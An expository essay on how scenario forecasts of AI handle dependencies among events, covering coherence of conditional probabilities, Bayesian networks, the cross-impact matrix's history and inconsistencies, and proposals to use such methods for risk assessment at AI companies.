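# Modelling how events depend on one another in scenario forecasts of AI

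## Why relations among events multiply faster than the events

Forecasts of AI development are often scenarios, or accounts of the coming years in which one development makes another more or less likely. A forecaster who expects AI systems to take over most AI research will usually also have a view on how governments would respond and whether companies would slow down first. These views concern relations among events, which far outnumber the events themselves. Four events form six pairs, and fourteen form 91. Three or more events can also act together in ways that can't be seen by looking at pairs alone. Nobody can judge every relation in a long list of events, so every method of scenario forecasting keeps some relations and drops the rest, whether or not its users notice. Much of the theory comes from work on other subjects, such as nuclear waste and defence planning. It applies to AI without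 change because it rests on counting and the rules of probability.

### Events, scenarios and probabilities

An *event* is something that either happens or does not happen by a stated date. Take four, all with a window from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028:

- **Incident:** a developer's own AI agents cause serious damage outside the company.
- **Pause:** at least two leading developers stop training their most capable models for three months or more.
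- **Law:** a binding national law on the most capable AI models takes effect in the United States.
- **Automation:** AI systems do most of the research work at a leading AI developer.

Definitions like these have to be precise, because two forecasters who interpret an event differently will also disagree about everything connected with it. For example, a pause by a single company, such as OpenAI's in 2026, does not count as a pause here.

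A *scenario* is one combination of outcomes for all the events. In one scenario, for example, the incident and the law happen but the pause and automation do not. Four events with two possible outcomes each make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 scenarios. Policy and corporate exercises usually include only four to eight, according to Salo, Tosoni and colleagues in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*.

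The *joint distribution* gives each of the 16 scenarios a probability, and these sum to 1. A forecaster can use it to calculate any other probability involving the four events. The probability of a pause, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of the eight scenarios that contain one.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. P(pause | incident), for example, is the probability of both events divided by the probability of an incident. If a forecaster gives, to use invented figures, 40% to an incident, 20% to a pause, and 40% to a pause given an incident, then the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. P(incident | pause) is therefore 16/20, or 80%. The probability of a pause without an incident is the remaining 4%, so the probability of a pause given no incident is 4/60, or about 7%. The two events' individual probabilities and one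 conditional probability are enough to calculate every other probability for the pair.

This also means she can contradict herself. If she also put P(incident | pause) at 50%, the probability of both would be 10% by one route and 16% by the other. Her judgements would lack *coherence*, the property that at least one joint distribution satisfies all of them. Checking pairs one at a time can miss incoherence. Suppose three events each have a probability of 50% and no two of them ever happen together. The judgements about any one pair are coherent, since exactly one of the two events then happens. The judgements about all three are not, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events would sum to 150%. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give a less obvious example about the future electricity supply of an invented island.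 Their estimates look reasonable, yet the implied joint probabilities for nuclear power and renewables sum to 1.014.

### Evidence and cause

In the example above, news of an incident doubles the probability of a pause, from 20% to 40%. News of a pause also doubles the probability of an incident, from 40% to 80%, though nobody would think the pause caused the incident. As Salo and colleagues point out, P(A|B) divided by P(A) always equals P(B|A) divided by P(B), so saying that B is evidence for A is different from saying that B makes A likelier by influencing it.

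One event can be evidence for another even when neither influences the other. Roponen and Salo use the example of a building with a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. Neither sets off the other, but each is a good sign that the other is ringing, because a fire triggers both. Law and pause may be related in the same way. Suppose that an incident raises the probability of a law from 10% to 50%, that law and pause don't influence each other, and that they are independent once we know whether an incident has happened. The probability of a law is then 26%, and the probability of law and pause together is 8.4%, so P(pause | law) is about 32%. A forecaster who reads that the law has taken effect should therefore raise her estimate of a pause from 20% to about 32%. But a legislature that passed the law to bring about a pause would not make one more likely, because the example assumes that the law has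 no effect on a pause.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that developers of artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries, recommends causal mapping for studying influences and cross-impact analysis for studying correlations. But according to Roponen and Salo, people using many of the early cross-impact methods estimated probabilities by thinking about causes, so a table of their estimates could mix the two. Suppose two experts are asked how much a law multiplies the chance of a pause. One answers 1.6 because the law's passage is evidence that a pause is more likely, and the other answers 1 because the law itself has no influence on that chance. Both are right, but averaging their answers is meaningless because they answered different questions.

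Forecasters need conditional probabilities to update on news and causal probabilities to choose a policy. The causal ones are harder to obtain.

### The count

With n events, there are n ways to pick the first event in a pair and n − 1 ways to pick the second. That makes n(n − 1) directed pairs, where "law given pause" and "pause given law" count separately, or n(n − 1)/2 pairs if direction doesn't matter. The number of groups of k events is C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!), where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The joint distribution has 2ⁿ entries, but they sum to 1, so the last entry follows from the others and only 2ⁿ − 1 are free.

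A forecaster can specify the joint distribution of n events by giving a probability for every scenario or by giving, for every group of one or more events, the probability that all of them happen. The second method takes 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities. For fourteen events, that is 16,383, including 14 for single events, 91 for pairs, 364 for triples and 1,001 for groups of four. A forecaster who has estimated the probabilities for every single event and every pair has supplied 105 of them.

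| Events (n) | Pairs | Directed pairs | Groups of three | Groups of two or more | Free numbers in the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 120 | 1,013 | 1,023 |
| 14 | 91 | 182 | 364 | 16,369 | 16,383 |
| 24 | 276 | 552 | 2,024 | 16,777,191 | 16,777,215 |

At two minutes a judgement, an expert could assess the 182 directed pairs for fourteen events in about 6 hours, which is a tiring but possible day. The full distribution would take about 546 hours, or nearly fourteen working weeks. The bigger problem is probably that most of those weeks would go on combinations of six, seven or eight events that no expert could tell apart with any confidence. A fifteenth event would add 28 directed pairs and 16,384 free numbers.

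If only probabilities matter, 91 judgements are enough instead of 182, because P(A|B), P(A) and P(B) determine P(B|A). Asking in both directions still provides a check on coherence, and if the question is about causes, the influence of a law on pauses and the influence of pauses on a law need separate judgements.

In an online discussion of a fourteen-dimension model of advanced AI, one participant suggested that experts who disagree about when very capable AI will arrive might still roughly agree on the dynamics, meaning how one variable bears on another. The reply was that fourteen variables make 91 pairwise dynamics to agree on, and that it would be good to have data on whether experts' conditional forecasts converge at all. That seems the right data to ask for. Experts might easily agree on most of the 91, so the number alone does not settle the disagreement, but it does show how much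 anyone hoping for "agreement on dynamics" is assuming.

### More than two states, and order

Many factors have more than two possible states. Regulation, for example, may be absent, voluntary or binding. The number of scenarios is the product of the numbers of states, so ten factors with five states each, an example from Salo and colleagues, give 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, scenarios. Roponen and Salo applied their method to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces, using eleven factors with three states each, which gave 3¹¹ = 177,147 scenarios.

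The number of pairwise entries also grows, because each pair of factors needs a small table setting one factor's states against the other's. N factors with m states each give N(N − 1)m²/2 cells, or 495 in the Finnish case. But once the probability of each state on its own is fixed, only four cells in a three-by-three table are free, and the other five follow by subtraction. All 55 tables together therefore contain at most 220 independent judgements, compared with 177,146 free numbers in the joint distribution.

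The number of possible histories grows further when the order of events counts. A pause after an incident is a response to it, while a pause before the incident may have been an attempt to prevent it, and the two histories could lead to quite different laws. The four events have 65 possible ordered histories: one in which nothing happens, 4 with a single event, 12 with two events, 24 with three and 24 with all four. Fourteen events have about 237 billion. According to the Millennium Project's *Futures Research Methodology*, the first computer programs for the cross-impact matrix, a table of pairwise relations, handled order by taking the events in random sequence and repeating the whole run many times.

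### A published count of 16.8 million

IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), an article for managers from the Swiss business school, uses a large count of this kind to argue that scenario planning no longer works for AI. Its author, Stefan Michel, listed 24 technologies that interact with the development of AI, including quantum computing, blockchain and wearable devices. Using ChatGPT-4, he calculated that a strategist would have to follow 16,777,239 "combinations of cross-fertilization", which he considered impossible.

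Michel's figure is slightly wrong. A set of 24 technologies has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 subsets, including the empty set. Excluding the empty set and the 24 single technologies leaves 16,777,191 groups of two or more. Michel's number is 48 higher, the result one would get by adding the 24 single technologies instead of subtracting them.

An error of 48 in nearly 17 million hardly matters. The bigger problem is the inference, because the count depends only on the number 24. Twenty-four coin tosses form just as many groups, even though the tosses don't affect one another. Five technologies need attention as a group of five only if their joint effect can't be worked out from their pairs, triples and fours, and somebody has to give a reason for thinking so. The list includes no such reasons. It could also easily have been shorter or longer; for example, "advanced machine learning algorithms" and "deep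 learning and neural networks" are separate entries.

The argument would also count against scenario planning at Shell, where Michel accepts that it worked. The main unknown there was the oil price, which he notes depended on a set of other developments. Those developments could be grouped too, but the planners were able to use a single variable that summed up much of what mattered to the company. Perhaps no such variable exists for AI, and Michel may be right that AI is harder to plan for. But showing this would require evidence that the technologies depend on one another densely and in groups, which a count of possible groups doesn't provide.

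### Why pairs do not fix the whole

Even if most large groups of events can be ignored, careful judgments about pairs do not in general determine the relations among larger groups, and three events are enough to prove this.

Let incident, pause and law each have probability 1/2, and let every pair be independent, so that any given two both happen with probability 1/4. Write t for the probability that all three happen. The other seven scenarios then have these probabilities:

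- Two particular events happen and the remaining one does not: 1/4 − t. There are three such scenarios.
- One particular event happens alone: 1/2 − t − 2(1/4 − t) = t. There are again three.
- Nothing happens: 1 − t − 3(1/4 − t) − 3t = 1/4 − t.

Probabilities cannot be negative, so t must lie between 0 and 1/4. Every value in that range, including t = 1/8 for full independence, gives a valid joint distribution with the same single and pairwise probabilities. In *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) trace one of the earliest examples of this kind to Bernstein. A general upper bound they discuss gives the same maximum of 1/4.

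When t = 0, either none of the three events happens or exactly two do. After an incident, a law is therefore certain if there is no pause and impossible if there is one. A forecaster asked all six directed questions about pairs would correctly answer "no effect" each time, yet would entirely miss how the three events depend on one another. This dependence is a *higher-order interaction*, an effect of three or more events that cannot be derived from their pairs.

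Real events will seldom follow such an extreme pattern, but a milder version is plausible. After an incident, legislators may feel less need to act if companies have already paused voluntarily, and more if they have carried on. Leaving out this three-way relation doesn't affect the probability of a law given an incident, which involves only two of the events. It does matter for the probability that incident, pause and law all happen, because the pairwise probabilities allow any value from zero to twice the value under independence. The possible error grows as more events are combined.

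When many distributions fit the experts' estimates equally well, a rule inside the software often determines which one is used. Roponen and Salo state that they start the calculation from equal values, which yields a result close to the uniform distribution. They consider this appropriate where the experts have said nothing about the dependencies. They also describe how to search among the equally good distributions for the one that makes a chosen scenario most likely. A forecaster who did this routinely could report a range instead of a single figure, which would better reflect how little the pairwise estimates determine.

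Pairwise judgements can also conflict, as the 1.014 showed, and such conflicts are hard to detect. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that deciding whether any joint distribution fits a given set of single and pairwise probabilities is an NP-complete problem. In the worst case, the work required by every known method grows explosively with the number of events. Fourteen events are still manageable, because a computer has only 16,384 scenario probabilities to solve for.

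Salo and colleagues try to prevent contradictory judgements. Before each new judgement, their procedure computes the range that the earlier ones leave open, and the expert answers within it. Roponen and Salo let experts contradict themselves and then look for the distribution closest to what they said, which is faster and less of a burden on the experts. Jackson and Lawton had already set out requirements for admissible sets of probabilities in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (1976), where they also expressed misgivings about how practitioners were handling them.

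### Cutting the work

A forecaster can drop events, drop relations, or drop probabilities. Most methods do more than one of these.

**Dropping events** saves the most work for the least thought. Going from fourteen events to ten cuts the directed pairs from 182 to 90 and the free numbers from 16,383 to 1,023. Salo and colleagues give a usable test for whether to include another factor. The new factor adds little if the outcome of interest is equally likely whatever state that factor takes, or if a factor already on the list fully determines the new one. If every binding law came with a new regulator, "a new regulator exists" would add nothing to "law".

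Leaving out an event affects a forecast differently from leaving out a scenario. A forecaster who leaves out automation still has a complete set of scenarios for the other three events, and her probabilities average over whether automation happens. If she instead writes up only five of the 16 scenarios and adds up their risk, her total omits the risk in the other eleven and is too low unless she corrects for it.

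**Dropping relations** is the idea behind the *Bayesian network*, a graph without loops in which arrows lead into each event from its direct predecessors. The forecaster gives an event's probability only for each combination of outcomes of those predecessors. To see where the saving comes from, put the four events in the order incident, pause, law, automation. By the chain rule of probability, the joint distribution is

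P(incident) × P(pause | incident) × P(law | incident, pause) × P(automation | incident, pause, law).

The four terms need 1, 2, 4 and 8 numbers, which makes 15, as before, so ordering the events does not reduce the total. The total falls only when the forecaster claims that some events are conditionally independent. One such claim is that once we know whether there has been a pause and whether there is a law, learning whether there has been an incident does not change the probability of automation. This claim removes one arrow and reduces the last term from 8 numbers to 4.

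If no event has more than two predecessors, each needs at most 2² = 4 numbers. The first event in the order has no predecessor and the second has at most one, so fourteen events need at most 1 + 2 + (12 × 4) = 51 numbers. At two minutes each, that takes less than two hours instead of 546. Having fewer dependencies also reduces the computation needed. When Roponen and Salo tried to fit all scenario probabilities at once, their workstations ran out of memory at some tens of thousands of scenarios. With the experts' judgements of conditional independence, a laptop handled all 177,147 Finnish scenarios in 3.9 seconds.

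The ban on loops is especially inconvenient for AI forecasts. Automation of research may make incidents more likely, an incident may prompt a pause, and a pause would delay automation. To represent this loop in a Bayesian network, the forecaster has to split the events by date (automation by mid-2027, incident in the second half of 2027, and so on), which lengthens the list again. The arrows also need not stand for causes. An arrow in either direction between two events can represent the same joint distribution, so reading it as an influence adds an assumption.

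More important, leaving out an arrow is a strong claim, though it can look like no claim at all. Salo and colleagues show this in an illustrative calculation for a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, with nine factors and 1,152 scenarios. They computed the highest probability of breaching the radiation limit that was compatible with the inputs. With plain probabilities alone, it was 0.576. Adding estimates for the relations along the network's arrows lowered it only to 0.571. They then specified that six of the factors were almost independent of one another, which lowered it to 0.427. Nearly all of the reduction came from relations that the model treated as practically absent.

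**Dropping probabilities** means asking only which outcomes go together. Experts rate how well each pair of outcomes fits, typically from −3 to 3, and an algorithm picks out the combinations whose parts support one another. Roponen and Salo grant that such methods are easy to use and suit exploration, but without probabilities nobody can say how likely a surviving scenario is or calculate an expected loss. The algorithm can also reject almost every scenario. Salo and colleagues cite a published example in which 3 of 324 scenarios passed, and they construct inputs for which none does. Their main objection is that these methods can understate risk by leaving out scenarios whose parts fit badly together but which still have a fair probability. A serious incident followed by neither a pause nor a law may be one such scenario.

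## The cross-impact matrix and its proposed use by AI companies

The cross-impact matrix covers the effect of each event on each of the others, but leaves out interactions among three or more events. A forecaster lists the same events down the side of a table and along the top, and fills each cell with a judgement of how the row's event would change the chance of the column's event. Forecasters have used such tables since the 1960s, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* proposes that AI developers use them too. Experts who fill in the cells one at a time can easily contradict themselves. The method has had this problem from the start, and developers who adopt it will have to deal with it.

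### From a card game to a computer program

*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces the method to 1966, when Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether a forecast could start from people's views of how future events affect one another. They first applied the idea in a game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away by the thousand as a promotion. Each card described one event and gave its probability, which was largely Gordon and Helmer's own judgement. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it affected other events, for example that event 12 became 10 percent more likely and event 53 became 15 percent less likely, with a short reason for each. By the end, players had sorted the cards into a stack of events that had happened and a stack of those that had not.

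Players could also "invest" in an event to raise its chances, as a company might by funding research. Sometimes the best investment was in a different event, one or two steps removed, that would make the desired one more likely.

A single game produces only one scenario, and much of it depends on luck. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward therefore programmed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and published the work as *Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting*. Their programs worked almost exactly like the game, except that they expressed the impacts as numbers from −10 to +10. The computer played the game many times and counted how often each event happened, which gave each event a new probability that took the impacts into account.

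The method needs a rule for converting impacts into changes in probability, and the simplest rules fail near 0% and 100%. An event with a 95% probability cannot become 10 percent more likely, because adding either ten percentage points or a tenth of 95% would take it above 100%. The later version of the method avoids this by working with odds.

### How a run works

Gordon's guide describes a procedure that comes to seven steps:

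1. List the events. Most studies include between 10 and 40, and anything left off the list has no influence on the result.
2. Give each event an initial probability of happening by a chosen year.
3. For each directed pair, ask experts what the new probability of the second event would be if the first one happened.
4. Have a computer pick an event at random and then a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's probability, the event happens.
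5. Adjust the odds of the other events to reflect that outcome.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every event has an outcome. This completes one play.
7. Run a large number of plays. The share of plays in which an event happens is its final probability, which the forecaster compares with the initial one.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Take the incident and the pause again, with initial probabilities of 40% and 20%, and suppose an expert says that a pause would have a 40% chance after an incident. The odds of a pause are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 at the start and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 after an incident, so an incident multiplies them by about 2.67. The adjustment in step 5 is then

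new odds of a pause = old odds of a pause × 2.67.

If the computer decides that no incident happens, it uses a second ratio. The expert doesn't have to supply this one, because the probability of a pause without an incident follows from the other figures and is about 7%. That corresponds to odds of 0.07 and a ratio of about 0.29. However large the ratio, the resulting probability never passes 100%. (Gordon's formula starts from the *initial* odds. In a play with three or more events it would have to start from the current odds, or each outcome would wipe out the effect of the one before.)

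Experts can estimate the initial probabilities in step 2 in two ways. In the original version, and in some later ones, they judged each event assuming that none of the others had happened. The initial probability of a pause would then be closer to 7% than to 20%, and the run would be used to work out the effect of the other events. In the version that Gordon calls more elegant, experts give the overall probability with all the other events already in mind. Running the matrix should then return roughly the same probabilities, and a difference points to inconsistent judgements or to missing interactions among three or more events. If the questionnaire doesn't specify which kind of probability to give, the answers will be a mixture of both.

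Once the matrix is complete, a forecaster can set one event's probability to 100%, run the matrix again and see what changes. Gordon illustrates this with five events in the chemical industry. The chance of declining returns on conventional research is 20%, but only 5% if much chemical research moves onto computers. When he sets the probability of the move to computers to 100%, however, the chance of declining returns comes out at 13% rather than the 5% in the matrix.

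The random order explains the gap. In about half of the plays, the computer simulates declining returns first, at the original 20%, and the move to computers comes too late to affect it. In the other half, it simulates declining returns second, at about 5%, so the average is 12.5%. The same averaging reproduces all eight results of Gordon's two tests to within about one percentage point.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the experts meant. If the 5% was a conditional probability, the test should have returned 5%. If it described an influence only on events still to come, halving the effect is reasonable, provided both orders are equally likely. For the incident and the pause, a random order would put the chance of a pause at 30% instead of 40% when an incident is certain. A forecaster who wants to know what follows an incident should have the computer decide the incident first in every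 play.

### When the judgements contradict one another

Gordon gives a test for impossible answers. Suppose one event has a probability of 50% and another 60%. Out of 100 possible futures, at least 10 must then contain both, so an expert can't also say that the first never happens when the second does. In general,

(P(a) + P(b) − 1)/P(b) ≤ P(a|b) ≤ P(a)/P(b),

which in this case puts P(a|b) between about 17% and 83%.

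Later work states the same limits more simply. Salo and colleagues define the cross-impact multiplier as

C = P(a|b)/P(a),

the factor by which b's occurrence raises or lowers the probability of a. Laurila (2023), in *Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method*, writes out why the direction makes no difference. P(a|b) is P(a and b)/P(b), so C equals P(a and b)/(P(a)P(b)), and swapping a and b leaves this unchanged. The upper limit follows at once. Since P(a|b) cannot exceed 1, C cannot exceed 1/P(a), and since P(b|a) cannot exceed 1 either, C cannot exceed 1/P(b). The more probable event sets the tighter limit:

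C ≤ 1/max(P(a), P(b)).

Suppose an expert accepts a 40% chance of a serious incident and a 20% chance of a pause, and says that an incident would triple the chance of a pause to 60%. These estimates are inconsistent, even though a 60% chance of a pause after a serious incident sounds quite reasonable. The probability of both events would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, which is more than the 20% chance of a pause under any circumstances.

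| Multiplier | Pause given incident | Both events | Pause given no incident | Incident given pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 16% | about 7% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 24% | impossible (−7%) | impossible (120%) |

The multiplier can be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5, and even that is extreme, because it means companies never pause unless there has been an incident.

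The expert can't make the tripling possible by raising the probability of a pause. As long as the probability of an incident is 40%, no event can become three times as likely because of it, because the event's starting probability, here 20%, already includes the futures in which an incident happens. The expert may well have been comparing a world with an incident to a world without one, in which case the answer is coherent. A pause then has a 33% chance after an incident and an 11% chance otherwise. The weighted average is 20%, and an incident multiplies that 20% by 1.67. It would help to ask experts for these two probabilities instead of a factor.

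Entries within the limits can still be inconsistent, because each pair of events has two cells, and both must imply the same probability of the two events happening together. In Gordon's chemical example, all 20 entries pass his test, but in eight of the ten pairs the two entries imply different probabilities for both events happening. The worst case is the pair from the test above. The probability of declining returns falls from 20% to 5% if research moves onto computers, while the probability of a move to computers rises from 25% to 50% if returns decline. The first entry makes the probability of both 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25%, and the second makes it 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

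Both entries make sense as causal claims, since companies with declining returns would try computers, and computers would then improve the returns. But the entries can't both be conditional probabilities for the same period, because the multiplier for a pair of events is the same in both directions and so can't be above 1 in one and below 1 in the other. Gordon's figures are only an illustration, but he helped invent the method, and experts new to it are unlikely to do better without help.

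Comparing final with initial probabilities can miss such a contradiction. In the earlier example of incoherence, one answer put the probability of both an incident and a pause at 16%, and a conflicting answer put it at 10%. The program calculates the chance of each event *without* the other from the initial probabilities, so a matrix of these two events returns the initial 40% and 20% whichever event it decides first. The contradiction affects only the joint probability, where it is hidden because the program's figure of about 13% is an average over the two orders.

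With three or more events, the program can produce wrong probabilities even from fully coherent judgements. In the earlier example, an incident raises the chance of a law to 50% and a pause has no effect on the law. The overall chance of a law is 26%, but it is 42% given a pause, because a pause is a sign that there has been an incident. When a play contains both an incident and a pause, the program multiplies the odds of a law once for each and arrives at about 67%. The right figure is 50%, since the pause adds no information about the law once the incident is known, but a matrix of pairs cannot record that the two pieces of evidence overlap. Over all possible orders, the final probability of a law is about 26.3%, so close to 26% that nobody would look for an error.

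### Attempts at a repair

Gordon thinks only the participants can decide which of two conflicting judgements to change, and that what they learn by doing so is one of the method's main benefits. Other researchers changed the questions or the calculation.

Norman Dalkey put conditional probabilities into the matrix in 1972. This made errors easier to find because probabilities, unlike impact scores such as +6, can be checked against the rules of probability. In the example above, those rules exclude a 60% chance of a pause.

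SMIC, which J.C. Duperrin and Michel Godet developed in 1974, asks experts for three kinds of probability: the initial one, the one if another event happens and the one if it does not. The third makes inconsistent answers easy to spot. For example, an expert who gives 40% for an incident, 20% for a pause and 60% for a pause after an incident would have to give an impossible −7% for a pause without an incident to be consistent. Asking for the third kind nearly doubles the number of questions. Fourteen events require 14 initial probabilities and 364 conditional ones. According to Gordon, users of SMIC applied it to aircraft construction, geopolitics and the nuclear industry, and sometimes collected the answers by post.

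Murray Turoff took a different approach in 1972. *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, by Turoff and Bañuls, describes a later version that converts probabilities to a scale on which influences add up. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. Each event also has a term for influences outside the model. In their example, Turoff estimated how 18 events bear on the success of a software project. A full matrix would have needed 306 conditional probabilities, but treating four events as starting conditions and four as final outcomes reduced the work to about 196 estimates. The outside terms made up 9% of the total influence, but this figure is based on Turoff's own estimates, so it can't measure how much he overlooked.

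Turoff's approach doesn't restore coherence; he and Bañuls treat the estimates as judgements about causes that need not obey the rules of probability. His way of forming a scenario also discards most of the uncertainty. In 1972 he assumed that every event with a probability of at least 50% happens and that the others don't. With the incident at 40% and the pause at 20%, this leaves only the scenario in which neither happens, which has a probability of just 56% when the multiplier is 2. Similarly, in the software example, the chance of excessive development costs rises from 60% to certainty for a company that prefers ready-made software and lacks both computer-literate managers and a unit to evaluate its systems.

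Salo's group at Aalto University in Finland looks for a joint distribution that fits the judgements. The group turns each judgement into a constraint on the scenario probabilities and computes the lowest and highest risk the constraints allow. An expert can give a range for a multiplier instead of a single figure. If she says only that the multiplier for incident and pause lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the probability of both lies between 12% and 20%, and the probability of a pause without an incident lies between 0% and 8%.

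Laurila explains that Roponen and Salo's method searches for the distribution closest to the experts' judgements one factor at a time. It starts with the probabilities of the first factor, then chooses conditional probabilities for the second that fit the experts' multipliers as closely as possible, measured by the sum of squared differences. It then does the same for each remaining factor. The overall probability of each state must match the experts' figure exactly, so where their judgements conflict, the method departs from their multipliers.

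In the example of the incident and the pause, fitting only the multiplier of 3 gives a target joint probability of 24%. The highest possible value is 20%, so the calculation returns 20%. The result is a proper joint distribution, but it gives a pause without an incident a probability of zero, which the expert never stated and probably doesn't believe. When the closest distribution contains a zero that the expert didn't state, the forecaster should go back to the expert.

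The experts' rating scale can cause the same problem. *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis* (Haapasalo, 2025) describes the group's rule for converting a rating V between −3 and 3 into a multiplier of 2 to the power V. A rating of 3 therefore means one event makes the other eight times as likely, which is possible only if neither event has a probability above 12.5%. For the incident and the pause, +1 is the only positive whole-number rating consistent with their probabilities.

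Haapasalo tested whether it would be better to apply the multiplier to the odds instead of the probability. Tripling the odds of a pause raises its probability from 20% to 43%, which is coherent, but multiplying them by five raises it to 56%, above the limit of 50%. The odds version therefore allows larger multipliers but can still produce incoherent probabilities. It also loses the symmetry. If an incident doubles the chance of a pause from 20% to 40%, it multiplies the odds of a pause by 2.67, while a pause multiplies the odds of an incident by 6. In the tests, the two versions agreed on the most probable scenarios and differed significantly on the rest. Haapasalo concluded that both were viable and that the new one had no practical advantage. The disagreement matters more for risk assessment than this conclusion suggests, because the scenarios of most concern are often among the less probable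 ones.

These methods make the result coherent, but the conclusions a forecaster can draw from it still depend on what the experts were asked. Laurila applied Roponen and Salo's method to civilian and military drones in Finland in 2040. In the most probable scenarios, civilian drones are mass products that anyone can own, under laws much like today's, and military drones are hard to detect but cheap to destroy. Laurila also reports that the military factors had more impact on the civilian ones than the reverse. The multiplier is the same in both directions, so this finding can't show which way the influence runs.

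### How accurate the method is

There is very little evidence on whether cross-impact forecasts come true. Gordon wrote in 1994 that some uses of the method assume people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than the probabilities of single events, and that this assumption was unproved. Nearly thirty years later, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reported theoretical arguments for the method's accuracy but found no empirical studies.

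The theoretical arguments for the method are that it makes forecasts consistent with one another and that it gets forecasters to think about interactions they would otherwise ignore. The second argument seems stronger, because consistency rules out some wrong answers but doesn't show which of the remaining ones is right. The consistent rows in the table above range from one where an incident has no effect on whether there is a pause to one where a pause can't happen without an incident. Haapasalo's tests don't settle the question either, because they compare two versions of the method with each other and not with later events.

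In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. It has a somewhat better record than the cross-impact matrix. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* cites evidence that it usually does better than unstructured group discussion or the average of individual judgements, at least for short-range forecasts and known quantities. The support for long-range forecasts is thin, though the cross-impact matrix has less. The paper cites only one such study, a 30-year exercise on the mental health profession in the United States, in which participants were right about 14 of 18 scenarios.

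### The proposal to AI companies

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed ten techniques that other industries use to assess risk. They suggest cross-impact analysis for important decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model, and for planning for the next year or several years. Their main example is competition between developers. A company would list events such as new models from its rivals, new funding rounds and the founding of new companies. It would then ask experts for the probability of each event and its effect on each of the others. Software would check the estimates for consistency, map the stronger and weaker relations and generate likely scenarios. The company could then change single inputs to see which matter most, or test how releasing its own model would affect the other events.

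That last use needs more care than Koessler and Schuett give it. They describe cross-impact analysis as a technique for correlations, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the effects of the release. Two developers may release models in the same month because both have just gained access to better chips. P(rival releases | we release) would then be high even if neither would react to the other, and holding back a model would not slow the rival. The company should ask the experts what the rival would do if the company released the model and what it would do if the company did not, with everything else up to that point the same. If a program simulates the events in random order, it should still start with the release, or it will understate the effect.

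Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" the method, the weakest of their three grades. They strongly recommend the Delphi technique and recommend causal mapping, in which a group draws the influences among events as a diagram. Their reservations are partly practical, since cross-impact analysis is complicated and gathering and analysing the opinions can take several months, which may be too long for a company about to release a model. Gordon had already warned that a 40-by-40 matrix requires 1,560 judgements and that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Koessler and Schuett advise starting with the company's own experts and existing software, and bringing in outsiders only if this proves useful. They also advise asking for probabilities instead of ratings from −3 to 3, which makes contradictions easier to catch.

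Their other reservation, which is more serious for catastrophic risk, is that most of the software relies on repeated random plays, which concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be absent from about nine out of ten runs of 1,000 plays. More plays would fix this, but they can't make up for a missing relation among three events that makes the scenario far more likely than the relations between pairs of events imply.

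The paper cites a set of global scenarios by Kilian and colleagues as an existing application of the method to AI. Its closest example from inside a company is simpler. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted, among other things, that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. That prediction concerns only how the launch date affects the behaviour of rivals. For a single decision, a few such questions may be more useful than a full matrix, because most of the matrix's cells have no bearing on the choice.

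### Pairs and triples of system aspects

More recently, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pairwise review of the properties of an AI system, borrowing from methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It divides a system and its surroundings into *aspects*, including the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields, its affordances (such as access to tools and other systems) and the parts of society or nature it might harm. Assessors first consider each aspect alone. In *aspect interaction analysis*, they then ask whether two aspects together could open a new route to harm, amplify a known risk or change its character.

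Assessors work through a table called the Aspect Interaction Matrix, column by column. Where they find a meaningful interaction, they write a new risk scenario, explain the mechanism and estimate its likelihood and severity. The step is optional, and five of the eleven assessment protocols include it, among them the one that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard assessments of medium depth. The accompanying workbook was still an early test version when they published the paper.

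The table is laid out like the cross-impact matrix, but its cells contain no conditional probabilities, so they can't contradict one another in the way described above. Its likelihood estimates are coarse, since each band covers a factor of ten. The highest band runs from 10% to 100%, so an incident that raised the chance of a pause from 20% to 60% would leave the pause in the same band. Such wide bands suit risks whose probability nobody knows to within a factor of ten, but they can't represent most of the dependence between events like these.

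For each group of aspects, the report card shows the highest risk level of any scenario instead of combining the risks of all the scenarios. This keeps low-risk scenarios from diluting the worst one, but the result can still be too low. Suppose that five mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 5% chance of causing harm that the framework classes as "severe". Each scenario receives a risk level of 6, and so does the group, although the chance that one of them causes such harm is 25%, which would put the risk at level 7.

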